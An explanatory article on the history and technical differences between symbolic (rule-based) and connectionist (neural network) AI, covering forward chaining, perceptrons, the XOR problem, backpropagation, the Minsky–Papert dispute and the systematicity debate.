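# Logical AI, connectionist AI, and whether neural networks resemble brains in ways that matter for safety

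## What logical AI and connectionist AI are

Symbolic AI and connectionist AI are two approaches to building intelligent machines, and researchers have argued over them since the 1950s. A symbolic system stores what it knows as explicit symbols and rules, such as "if the patient has a fever and a cough, then suspect a respiratory infection", and reasons by manipulating them. This approach is also called logical AI, classical AI, or GOFAI, short for "good old-fashioned AI", a phrase the philosopher John Haugeland coined in 1985. A connectionist system, usually called an artificial neural network or just a neural network, is a network of simple connected units. A number called a weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. The network learns from examples through many small adjustments to its weights, without anyone writing rules into it.

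Symbolic AI dominated the field until the 1990s. Neural networks took over after about 2012, and today's chatbots are neural networks. *Connectionist ideas and algorithms*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, lists the main features of the connectionist approach: very many simple processing elements, weighted connections that hold the network's knowledge, control that runs in parallel across the whole system, and an emphasis on learning internal representations automatically. A representation is an internal pattern that a system uses to stand for something. In a symbolic system it might be a formula, and in a neural network it is usually a list of numbers.

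### A rule base at work

Suppose a clinic writes four rules (they are made up, and too crude for real patients):

1. If fever and cough, then respiratory infection.
2. If respiratory infection and crackles in the lungs, then suspected pneumonia.
3. If suspected pneumonia, then order a chest X-ray.
4. If suspected pneumonia and penicillin allergy, then choose an antibiotic other than penicillin.

Each rule has the form h ← b₁ ∧ … ∧ bₘ, which means that the conclusion h holds if all the conditions b₁ to bₘ hold. Poole and Mackworth (2010), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 5.2*, give a procedure for running such rules, known as forward chaining. It starts with an empty set of established statements. It then repeatedly finds a rule whose conditions are all in the set and whose conclusion is not, and adds the conclusion, until no such rule is left. A plain fact counts as a rule with no conditions,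 so it can be added straight away.

A nurse now enters four facts about a patient: fever, cough, crackles in the lungs, penicillin allergy. At first only rule 1 can fire, because the other three rules need conclusions that nothing has established yet. Its conclusion makes rule 2 ready, and rule 2 in turn makes rules 3 and 4 ready. The program can print the whole chain:

| Step | Rule | Conditions met | Conclusion added |
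|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fever, cough | respiratory infection |
| 2 | 2 | respiratory infection, crackles | suspected pneumonia |
| 3 | 3 | suspected pneumonia | order a chest X-ray |
| 4 | 4 | suspected pneumonia, penicillin allergy | choose another antibiotic |

Swapping steps 3 and 4 wouldn't change the result, since the set only grows. The procedure finds every conclusion that follows from the rules and facts, and if those are true, so are the conclusions. A doctor who doubts the X-ray recommendation can read the table upwards from step 3 to find the rule or fact at fault. A program can also work backwards, starting with a query such as "order a chest X-ray?" and looking for rules that would support it. The textbook section *Propositional Definite Clauses* contrasts this top-down method with forward chaining. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that diagnosed blood infections, had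 about 450 rules and a way of handling uncertainty.

The toy version already has two limits. First, the word "fever" has no meaning within the program. If someone replaced it everywhere with "g17", every step would work the same way, so the table is readable partly because a person chose readable names. Second, the rules cover only the cases their author thought of. A patient with crackles in the lungs and a cough but no fever triggers no rule, however worried a doctor would be, until somebody adds one.

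### One artificial neuron

In *The Perceptron* (1958), the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt contrasted two views of memory. In the first, the nervous system stores coded images of what it has sensed, so anyone who understood the code could in principle discover exactly what an organism remembers. In the second, which Rosenblatt held and called "connectionist", the images may never exist. Experience instead changes the connections between cells, leaving a preference for one response over another. Rosenblatt used the perceptron, a hypothetical machine, to work out this idea.

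Its basic part is a unit that takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results together with one more number, the bias b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

A threshold unit outputs 1 (it "fires") if z is at least 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. A negative bias works as a threshold, because the unit fires only if the weighted inputs add up to at least the size of the bias. Many later networks use a smooth curve instead of this sudden jump. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) work through a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5, and inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The sum is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87, which an S-shaped curve called the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns into an output of 0.70.

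A threshold unit can learn its weights from examples. The rule, which Greenwald and Ewing (2026), in *Perceptrons*, describe as mistake-driven, leaves the weights alone when the answer is right. When the answer is wrong, it changes each weight like this:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (correct answer − actual answer) × input

Suppose a unit should flag any patient with a fever, a cough or both. The input x₁ is 1 for fever, and x₂ is 1 for cough. The starting weights are arbitrary, with 0.2 for fever, −0.4 for cough and a bias of −0.1. For a patient with both symptoms, the sum is 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.3, so the unit outputs 0 when the correct answer is 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, both weights rise by 0.2, and so does the bias, which counts as a weight on an extra input that is always 1. The new values are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, so the sum for the same patient is 0.3 and the unit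 outputs 1. Grosse's *Linear Classifiers* shows that adding the input to the weights raises the sum by the squared length of the input, which here is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Multiplying by the learning rate gives the rise of 0.6.

The correction also causes a new mistake: a patient with neither symptom now gets a sum of 0.1, so the unit flags a healthy person and the learning rule has to lower the bias again. If the four kinds of patient repeat in the order both, neither, cough only, fever only, the unit needs six corrections in all and makes no mistakes on the fourth pass. It ends with weights of 0.4 and 0.2 and a bias of −0.1. It then flags the same patients as the written rules "if fever, then flag" and "if cough, then flag", though nothing inside it looks like a rule. Because there are only three numbers, a reader can still work out those rules from them.

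Training of this kind always ends if some set of weights gets every example right. *Perceptrons* (2024), lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, proves this theorem, which Novikoff published in 1962. Let the weights be an arrow w that starts at zero, let the learning rate be 1, and let the two possible correct answers be +1 and −1. Let w* be an arrow of length 1 that gets every example right with a margin of at least γ, and let R be the length of the longest input.

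- Each correction moves w by at least γ in the direction of w*. After t corrections, w is therefore at least tγ long.
- A correction only happens after a mistake, when the added arrow does not point the same way as w. The squared length of w therefore grows by at most R² each time, and after t corrections w is at most R√t long.

Both can hold only if tγ ≤ R√t, which means t ≤ R²/γ². So the number of mistakes has an upper limit that depends only on the examples. Guarantees this clean are rare for neural networks. The Notre Dame notes call perceptrons "the only kind of neural network that we understand well".

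### What one unit cannot do, and two layers can

The theorem has a condition, and some very simple tasks fail it. XOR, short for "exclusive or", is the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A clinic might want it for two copies of the same test: if they disagree, repeat them. Suppose a single threshold unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b could compute XOR. Then four things would have to be true:

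- Input (0, 0) must give 0, so b < 0.
- Input (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ + b ≥ 0.
- Input (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ + b ≥ 0.
- Input (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b < 0.

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, or w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b. Since b is negative, −b is positive, so w₁ + w₂ + b > 0. But the last line requires w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, so no such weights exist.

A single unit cannot compute XOR because it draws one straight line through the plane of possible inputs and answers 1 only on one side of it. The two inputs that need a 1 sit at opposite corners of a square, the two that need a 0 sit at the other corners, and no straight line separates the two pairs. There are 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two yes-or-no inputs, and according to the course notebook *The XOR Problem*, a single unit can compute all of them except XOR and its opposite. The notebook also applies the perceptron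 rule to XOR for 100 passes. The weights cycle, with between one and four mistakes on each pass. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved the limitation in a 1969 book that became a central piece of evidence in the dispute over the perceptron.

A second layer removes the problem. Jurafsky and Martin give a network with two "hidden" units between the inputs and the output. Each unit is a ReLU, which outputs its sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The hidden units compute h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output unit computes y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂).

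| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

h₁ counts the positive tests, h₂ counts only those beyond the first, and the output unit subtracts twice h₂ from h₁. The hidden layer gives the inputs a new representation in which (0, 1) and (1, 0) are the same point and a single line can separate the cases. The bend in the ReLU is essential. If the hidden units passed on their sums unchanged, the output would be a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is itself a weighted sum, and the proof above would apply again.

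### Backpropagation

Somebody who already knew the answer chose those weights by hand. The perceptron rule could not have found them, because it requires the correct output of every unit it adjusts. The examples give the correct output only for the output unit, so they don't determine what h₂ should be. According to the course chapter *Breaking Through*, people in 1969 could design a multi-layer network for a known function but had no broadly effective way to train one.

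The method that came into general use is backpropagation. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, measure the network's error on an example as E = ½(y − d)², where y is the output and d the correct answer. They then work out, for each weight, how fast E would change if that weight changed slightly. This rate is the derivative ∂E/∂w. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

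change in w = −ε × ∂E/∂w

where ε is the learning rate. Smooth units make this possible, since a threshold unit's output stays flat almost everywhere and gives no hint about which way to go.

The XOR network makes a convenient example if one of its weights is wrong. Let the weight from h₂ to the output be −1, where it should be −2. For the input (1, 1) the hidden units give 2 and 1 as before, but the output is now 2 − 1 = 1. The correct answer is 0, so E = ½. Consider the weight w that runs from x₁ to h₂, currently 1. It affects the error only by way of h₂ and then y, and the chain rule of calculus multiplies the effects along that path:

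∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂y × ∂y/∂h₂ × ∂h₂/∂w = 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1

The first factor is y − d, the amount by which the output is too high. The second is the weight from h₂ to the output. The third is the input x₁, which is 1 (this factor would be 0 if h₂ were switched off). The product is negative, so raising w lowers the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, w goes from 1 to 1.1. That change alone lowers the output from 1 to 0.9 and the error from 0.5 to 0.405.

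The same calculation works for a network of any depth. The computer runs the network forwards to get an output, then works backwards from the error, computing each layer's derivatives from those of the layer above. One backward pass gives the derivative for every weight. In the example, changing all nine weights and biases at once corrects the output for (1, 1) from 1 to 0, but it also lowers the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0) from the correct value of 1 to 0.32. The total error over the four cases falls only from 0.50 to 0.46. This is why training takes small steps over many examples. Rumelhart and colleagues added up the derivatives over all their training cases before each change. They acknowledged that they had no counterpart to the perceptron theorem, since the method can settle on weights that no small change improves but that are not the best. They found that this rarely did much harm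 in practice.

They were most interested in what the hidden units came to represent. One of their networks learned to detect whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, its two hidden units implemented a solution that the researchers could explain completely. The weights on inputs at equal distances from the middle were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the weighted inputs from a symmetrical row added up to exactly 0.

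A larger network learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. Each training example was a triple, such as a person, the relationship "has aunt", and the aunt. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about nationality, generation or branch of the family. After training on 100 of the 104 triples, the network got the remaining four right. Of the six hidden units that received the person's name, one mostly separated English from Italian people, another encoded the generation, and another the branch of the family. A symbolic programmer would have written down these categories, or a rule such as "a parent's sister is an aunt". The network learned the categories during training, and researchers had to inspect the weights to find them.

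Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks of the same broad kind, with many more layers and a more complex design called the transformer. In the newer draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe them as networks that take in text and return a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. They report that these models have from under a billion to many trillions of weights and biases. Training adjusts the weights and biases by backpropagation, first to predict enormous amounts of text and then to follow instructions.

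### Interpretability, predictability and alignment

Debates about the safety of the two designs involve a few properties that are easy to confuse. One is interpretability, which is how well people can work out from a system's insides why it does what it does. The clinic's four rules and the mirror-symmetry network are both easy to interpret, so a system isn't unreadable just because it is neural. Interpretation gets harder as systems grow. Nobody can read a trillion weights the way Rumelhart and colleagues read theirs, and a rule base can also become too large for people to understand.

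Predictability is how well people can tell in advance what a system will do, including in untried situations. It does not always go with interpretability. Novikoff's theorem lets people make a firm prediction about how training will end without looking at the weights. A person can also understand every rule in a large collection and still fail to foresee what the rules will do together.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A program can be readable and predictable but still misaligned, such as a hospital program with the unintended rule "if the ward is full, then discharge the patient". Readability helps with alignment because someone can find the bad rule and delete it. In a neural network, the equivalent of that rule may be spread over thousands of weights that also affect other behavior.

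The first question is what each design implies for safety, meaning how far people can read, predict and align a system made of rules or one made of learned weights. The second is whether neural networks resemble brains and, separately, whether any resemblance is evidence about safety. Rosenblatt offered the perceptron as a theory of how brains store information. But Rumelhart and colleagues did not think their own procedure was a plausible account of how brains learn, and Jurafsky and Martin say that modern networks for language no longer draw on the early biological inspiration. Networks and brains may still resemble each other in some respects, and people have found that idea both comforting and alarming.

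## How the dispute ran and what kept it going

Rosenblatt's perceptron became famous in July 1958, when the US Office of Naval Research, which funded it, presented it to the press in Washington. The machine had not been built yet, so an IBM 704 computer simulated it. The simulation classified 100 randomly placed squares by whether they were on the left or right of its field of view, and got 97 right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce themselves and be conscious of their existence.

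The result was much narrower than the press coverage suggested. The perceptron compared pictures by how much they overlapped on its "retina", the grid of light sensors at its input, so it had learned only where the squares appeared. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) reconstructed the episode from interviews and documents, and pointed out that the perceptron could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size if both had appeared at random positions. Rosenblatt admitted this limit in print. But he also wrote in 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine capable of original ideas, and in 1962 he complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

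Researchers in symbolic AI were irritated, and some of them remembered Rosenblatt as a showman. The loudest critic was Marvin Minsky of MIT, who had built a neural network as a student and had attended the same high school as Rosenblatt. The two argued in public at conferences in the late 1950s and early 1960s, partly about money. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 network researchers wanted funds for bigger machines but "didn't seem to be going anywhere". He said that he and the mathematician Seymour Papert tried at that point to work out what such machines could do. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the work and that both men thought practical network projects were wasting funds and research effort. He added that most of their motivation was more fundamental, in that they wanted proofs in a field that relied on intuition.

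### What the 1969 book proved

The result was *Perceptrons*, which Minsky and Papert published in 1969. Their perceptrons have a layer of fixed detectors between the retina and the output unit. Each detector computes a number from some of the points on the retina. The output unit adds up these numbers, using learned weights, and compares the total with a threshold. The *order* of a perceptron is the largest number of points that any of its detectors uses. Without some limit on the detectors' inputs, there would be nothing to prove, since a single detector connected to the whole retina could compute the answer alone.

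One theorem concerns parity, the question of whether the number of black points is odd or even. For a retina of n points, a perceptron needs order n, which means that at least one detector has to look at everything. XOR is the case with two points. The proof goes roughly like this:

- Suppose a perceptron of order k computes parity. Rearranging the points of a picture doesn't change how many are black, so a copy of the perceptron with shuffled inputs also gets parity right. Now average the totals of all the possible shuffled copies. The average still falls on the correct side of the threshold for every picture.
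- This average depends only on m, the number of black points. Since no detector looks at more than k points, the average is a polynomial in m of degree at most k.
- As m goes from 0 to n, the correct answer alternates between even and odd, so the polynomial has to cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so k is at least n.

Another theorem shows that a perceptron cannot reliably detect whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, if each detector covers only a small patch of the retina. The proof reaches the same contradiction as the XOR proof. It can be shown with three long parallel lines and a short link at each end, where each link joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom one. If both links go to the top, the bottom line is separate, so the perceptron's total must be below the threshold. Moving either link to the bottom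 connects the figure, so either move alone must raise the total at least to the threshold. No detector covers both ends, so moving both links raises the total by the sum of the two increases. The perceptron therefore classifies the figure as connected, even though the top line is now separate.

Limiting the number of points per detector, rather than the size of the patch, does not help much. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, some detectors would have to cover many hundreds of points for the perceptron to determine whether a figure is connected. An ordinary program can do this easily by marking one black point, then its black neighbors, then theirs, and so on, and finally checking whether any black point is still unmarked. Minsky and Papert stressed this contrast, and Olazaran thinks it helped their case a lot because it set the digital computer and symbolic programming against the perceptron.

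The theorems are correct, but they cover only networks with one layer of adjustable weights and detectors with a limited view. Minsky and Papert had no theorem for networks with several adjustable layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people can't see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd, or which of the two tangled patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons* is in one piece. That is a good answer if the perceptron is meant to model human sight, as Rosenblatt wanted, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs a machine that can count. Olazaran notes that network researchers could switch between these two aims, modelling sight and building useful machines,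 depending on which was going better. Block's stronger complaint was that Minsky and Papert had treated the one-layer perceptron as the finished design, when Rosenblatt's group regarded it as a first step.

### Whether the book ended neural network research

Olazaran's evidence puts the crisis in neural network research several years earlier than the usual story does, in which Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* caused the field's collapse. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) gives a version of that story, describing the book as an "excommunication" and saying that researchers abandoned neural networks after Rosenblatt's death in 1971.

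The limits of early neural networks were known by the early 1960s. A 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins used XOR to explain what one-layer networks cannot do, and noted that nobody had found a general way to train the layers between input and output. Rosenblatt's 1962 book ended with a list of fifteen unsolved problems, two of which he called the "most baffling". One of these was telling a figure from its background, which is close to Minsky and Papert's problem of connectedness.

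The main American groups had also mostly stopped working on networks. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow's group looked for a way to train several layers and "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", as he told Olazaran. Around 1965 he turned to adaptive antennas, where the learning rule he had developed for single units worked very well. At the nearby Stanford Research Institute, Charles Rosen's network project ran out of money in 1966. His group then built Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its movements with symbolic methods. Of the three groups, only Rosenblatt's was still working on networks by 1969, and he was short of funds. Marvin Denicoff, who had managed grants at the Office of Naval Research, was sure that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book appeared. Denicoff's office could offer some $40,000 or $50,000, whereas the Defense Department's research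 agency, ARPA, could offer millions and had already chosen symbolic AI.

Most of this comes from people recalling events after more than twenty years, and several of them had a stake in how the story was told. But Widrow's paper on antennas dates from 1967, so memory is not the only evidence for the change of direction. Still, Minsky had been making many of the same arguments since the late 1950s, so they could have done damage long before the book appeared. He said in 1981 that the book had put a stop to papers on perceptrons. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on networks throughout the period and taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, remembered the effect as "dampening". The book most likely did not cause the collapse but made recovery much harder.

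The theorems were about one-layer networks, yet people came to cite them as proof that neural networks in general were hopeless. Olazaran argues that this "official history" took hold because symbolic AI was already winning, with ARPA's money and privileged access to computers behind it. The story then helped symbolic AI, since a field with no credible rival looks like the only reasonable way to proceed. He cites the editors of *Computers and Thought*, the main collection of early AI papers, who left neural networks out in 1963 because their progress was "barely discernible". He also cites Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, who in 1976 counted the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their own. In a 1996 article, Olazaran adds that people rewrote the official history once neural networks came back. It probably didn't help that AI insiders have written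 most of the field's histories, as Garvey (2018) observes in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*.

This explanation is convincing about the step from "one layer cannot do it" to "neural networks cannot do it", which no proof supported. It is less convincing as a complete explanation. Olazaran belongs to a school of sociologists who hold that evidence alone never settles a scientific controversy, and he finds nothing "intrinsically compelling" in Minsky and Papert's criticism. But a theorem about parity is compelling regardless of who funds the research. The lack of a training method was also a real obstacle, and it was why Widrow, who disliked the book, gave up.

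### Expert systems and the return of networks

Symbolic AI had its own collapse soon afterwards. Its founders had promised the military machine translation and capable robots, but delivered programs that worked in small artificial worlds. Funding for translation had already fallen in 1966, and a harsh official report by James Lighthill helped end public support in Britain in 1973. The approach recovered with expert systems, programs that took their rules from specialists. Edward Feigenbaum, who led this work, had told his former teachers Newell and Simon that chess and logic were "toy problems". He kept the rules in a long list that people could revise, and left the reasoning to a separate program, the inference engine. In the 1980s companies used such systems to configure computers, find faults in locomotives and look for mineral deposits.

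The boom in expert systems did not last. According to Cardon and colleagues, the systems became extremely complex, did poorly at tasks such as recognizing shapes, and often needed expensive specialized computers just as ordinary ones were getting cheap. Cheaper computers also helped the researchers whom the big symbolic laboratories had shut out.

Some of those researchers had been meeting since 1979, when Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson organized a workshop in La Jolla, California. In 1986 the group around David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Hinton published two volumes called *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a name they chose because "connectionism" had a bad reputation. That year Rumelhart and colleagues also published their paper on backpropagation, the method Widrow had been missing. Others had found it earlier, including Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970 and Paul Werbos in 1974, but it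 had not caught on.

Papert was unimpressed and pointed out that one of the new networks had needed 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle to learn XOR, a task with four cases. Learning to output 1 for (1, 0) and learning to output 1 for (0, 1) are each easy separately, but storing both in the same weights is harder. *Perceptrons* contained a proof that, in some situations, this added difficulty can be arbitrarily large. Papert also thought the connectionists had shown nothing about how their methods would perform on problems of realistic size, and he expected the methods to scale very badly.

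For a long time this warning seemed fair. Yann LeCun trained a network to read handwritten zip codes in 1989, using 9,298 examples, and banks and post offices adopted the technique. But in the 1990s most machine learning researchers came to prefer support-vector machines, which worked very well on small data sets and had better mathematics behind them. Their error is "convex", like a single bowl, so training always reaches the lowest point. Backpropagation has no such guarantee, and for years reviewers rejected papers on these grounds. LeCun replied that if a theory can't explain why a method works, the theory is wrong.

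The argument ended in October 2012, at a computer vision conference, with the results of ImageNet, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labeled examples. A researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues recalled that the best conventional entries got about 27% of the pictures wrong, while the neural network of Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky got 17% wrong. By the same account, someone asked LeCun whether these networks differed from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and he said they were exactly the same. He was exaggerating only slightly. The big changes were more data and faster computers, since graphics chips could train a network up to 70 times faster.

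Minsky and Papert's guess about networks with many layers was wrong, and so was Papert's later prediction about scale. It is less clear whether the detour set the field back two decades. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt lived in the wrong period and that a large machine would have been pointless at the time. Papert thought the 1980s demonstrations could easily have run on 1970 computers. That is plausible for XOR, but nobody could have trained the 2012 network in 1970.

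### Two camps in the citation record

Accounts like these depend on who gives them, so Cardon and colleagues also counted publications. They searched a large database of scientific publications and found 65,522 that used symbolic vocabulary, such as "expert system", "Prolog" and "theorem prover", and 106,278 that used connectionist vocabulary, such as "perceptron", "backprop" and "deep learning". They then compared how many works from each set researchers were citing at different times between 1935 and 2005, adjusting for the growth of science. Connectionist work leads in the early years, symbolic work from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist work again from the mid-1990s.

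The last date is odd because the researchers whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed remember 1995 to 2007 as a "colossal winter" for neural networks, when support was rare and conferences rejected their papers. The date and their memories can both be right, because the search terms also pick up work by engineers who used a small neural network as a tool and had no interest in theories of intelligence. The curve is probably a better record of how widely people used the methods than of which camp had prestige.

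Another weakness of the method is that searching for two vocabularies will produce two groups. Cardon and colleagues avoided this in a second analysis. They took 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence", found the 100 authors those publications cite most, and linked authors who were often cited in the same papers. A clustering algorithm then split the network into two groups, which matched the camps. But each group includes opponents as well as allies. The symbolic side includes the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, who attacked symbolic AI, and the connectionist side includes Vladimir Vapnik, whose support-vector machines had pushed neural networks aside. People seem to have argued mainly with others who shared their subject.

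A history by Newell, which Olazaran quotes, helps explain why there were two camps. In the 1950s, Newell wrote, researchers disagreed about whether a machine should work with symbols or continuous quantities, whether it should solve problems or recognize patterns, whether it should draw on psychology or the study of nerve cells, and whether it should perform well from the start or learn. These were separate questions, and many combinations of answers had supporters. By about 1965 the answers had formed two sets, and researchers who took one side on one question usually took the same side on the others.

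### Refusing the choice

Several people, including Minsky, have argued that the packages should be separated again. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990, reprinted in *AI Magazine* in 1991), Minsky calls the question of which approach is best "simply a wrong question" and blames both sides for the split. He argues that symbolic researchers cared too much about consistency and proof, and so built systems that broke down outside their specialties. In his view, this was why robots could assemble machinery in factories but could not help with the housework. He says the connectionists wanted networks with as little built-in structure as possible, and that these were bad at planning, parsing sentences and keeping track of several goals.

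Minsky thought both camps were copying physics, where a few laws explain a great deal, when they should have been copying biology. He suggested that when you hear "Mary gave Jack the book", you picture the scene, sense the movement, recall how giving usually goes and guess at Mary's motives, all in different kinds of representation. He thought a machine would need many kinds too, along with managers that switch to another when one gets stuck. Part of this attractive idea has held up poorly, because large language models now parse sentences and work through long arguments using fairly uniform layers whose abilities come mostly from training.

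Papert objected to the search for a universal mechanism, which he saw in both camps. Even if all thought did come from one mechanism, he argued, this would explain as little about a particular kind of thinking as the origin of life explains about a tiger's stripes. He wanted researchers to ask what networks are good for instead of whether they are good, and that question remained even after his forecast failed.

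Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made a more hostile argument in 2008. He called the choice between logic and neural networks a brilliant piece of marketing. He described logic as a good way to check that a conclusion follows from general statements, and he granted that backpropagation works well on many practical problems. But he saw them as two techniques among a great many, neither of which stands for order or freedom. He thought the marketing worked by presenting them as the only two options, so that every failure of symbolic AI looked like a point in favor of networks, even though such failures, however many, don't show which of the untried methods will work.

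Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each link carries probabilities, such as how likely a cough is given pneumonia. It spreads its work over many parts, copes with incomplete evidence and can learn from data, as a neural network does. It can also be written by hand like a logical system, and its conclusions follow provably from the axioms of probability. Yudkowsky argued that it was a separate approach rather than a mixture of the two. He also described a walking robot that learned to run in about a minute. Its controller had about twenty artificial neurons, and its builders had written a separate equation for each neuron and knew exactly how the controller worked. Other classifications had already included more than two approaches. According to a history in Communications of the ACM, the philosopher Andy Clark listed artificial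 life, the study of simulated organisms and evolution, as a third approach beside symbolic AI and connectionism in a 1996 textbook.

The best reply came from a reader who remembered the 1980s. He accepted that logic and neural networks aren't the only two methods, but said they represented two large regions, one of discrete and one of continuous mathematics. He thought the people were even further apart than the methods. AI researchers didn't learn continuous mathematics, use it or want it in their papers, and he suspected this was one reason backpropagation took so long to arrive. The two clusters in the citation network fit his description. His explanation for the delay fits the history less well, because Widrow was an engineer whose learning rule came straight from continuous mathematics, and he still didn't find backpropagation, which needs units with smooth thresholds where his had sharp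 ones.

People still argue about what Yudkowsky expected of neural networks in 2008. He wrote that they had also been failing to produce real AI for thirty years, though he added that this alone proved nothing. Some readers take his mockery as a sign that he didn't believe in neural networks, and count their later success against him. Others say that he was attacking a bad argument and the people selling it, or that his real worry was how hard such systems would be to make safe, and that he was wrong only about the timing. One critic claimed that he had preferred symbolic AI until about 2015, but in January 2026 withdrew some of the recollections behind this claim as unreliable. The 2008 essay doesn't support the claim, because in it Yudkowsky says that old-fashioned symbolic AI would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. The essay shows that he was unimpressed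 by neural networks, but it contains no forecast that anyone could check against later results.

### Hybrids

The success of deep learning hardened some views. Hinton said in 2017 that the people who took thoughts to be symbolic expressions had "made a huge mistake", and that a thought is just a very large list of numbers that causes other such lists. The best-known opponent of this view is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wants hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic components. As Cardon and colleagues summarize it, Marcus argued in 2017 and 2018 that neural networks do well on cases between the examples they have seen and badly on cases beyond them. He also argued that they need enormous amounts of labeled data, cannot easily take in knowledge that people already have, struggle to separate rules from instances, and are hard to explain. The criticism about labeled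 data has held up worst, since language models learn mostly from plain text, while the one about explanation has held up better.

Marcus now says that the field is coming to agree with him. In *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, he reports that LeCun has joined a company working on reasoning and world models (internal models of how the world behaves), and he treats this as a complete reversal. But his evidence is that the company's mission resembles a blueprint he published in 2020, and even he says only that it "sounds like" a neurosymbolic company. People can also try to build reasoning and world models out of neural networks alone, so an interest in them doesn't show that someone has accepted symbolic methods. One of Marcus's readers argued that when well-known people switch approaches, it reflects their disappointment with language models more than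 the merits of the new approach.

Marcus also argues that today's chatbots are already hybrids because of the conventional code around them. When someone asks a chatbot to multiply two long numbers, it may write a short program and run it on an ordinary interpreter, which follows explicit rules and gets the exact answer. He is right if "hybrid" describes the whole product, and the symbolic part does make its multiplication more reliable. But this falls short of the aim of symbolic AI's founders, who wanted to write down a system's knowledge. The interpreter contains no knowledge of the user's problem. The network has to work out that a program would help and what it should compute, then write it, and it learned to do all of that from examples. An engineer can read the program line by line, but the reason the network produced it is still encoded in the weights.

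## Whether neural networks can represent structured thought

Hinton's claim that a thought is just a very large list of numbers doesn't explain how such a list would distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", which express different thoughts with the same three words. A formula such as chase(cats, dogs) distinguishes them by giving each word its own place, but a list of numbers has no obvious places for words. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used this problem to argue that the mind cannot be a connectionist network.

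### The argument from systematicity

The argument that Fodor and Pylyshyn made in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* goes like this:

1. Thought is systematic. Anybody who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is not an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement.
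4. A symbol system builds its representations out of parts, so it is systematic without any further assumption.
5. A network's representations have no parts of this kind. A network with a node for "John loves the girl" need not have one for "the girl loves John".
6. Engineers could wire up a network to run a symbol system, but then the symbols would explain the thinking and the network would only be the hardware.

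Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate an unsystematic mind by imagining someone who learns a language from an enormous phrase book. You can learn any page of a phrase book without the others, so this person might know how to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" but have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Nobody has such gaps in their native language, or in their reasoning. For example, nobody can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" and from a similar sentence naming four people, but not from one naming three. Fodor and Pylyshyn are willing to bet that most animals are systematic too. If you can teach an animal to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, you can presumably teach it the reverse.

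An obvious reply to step 5 is to give the network separate features for "John as the one who loves" and "John as the one who is loved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that if both features are basic, the first is no more related to the second than to "has a handle", so nothing explains why a mind with one always has the other. For step 6, they pointed to the VAX, a computer of the time. It is also a network of switches that pass signals around, but its programs should be understood as operations on symbols. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) calls the choice between steps 5 and 6 a "potentially devastating dilemma" for connectionism.

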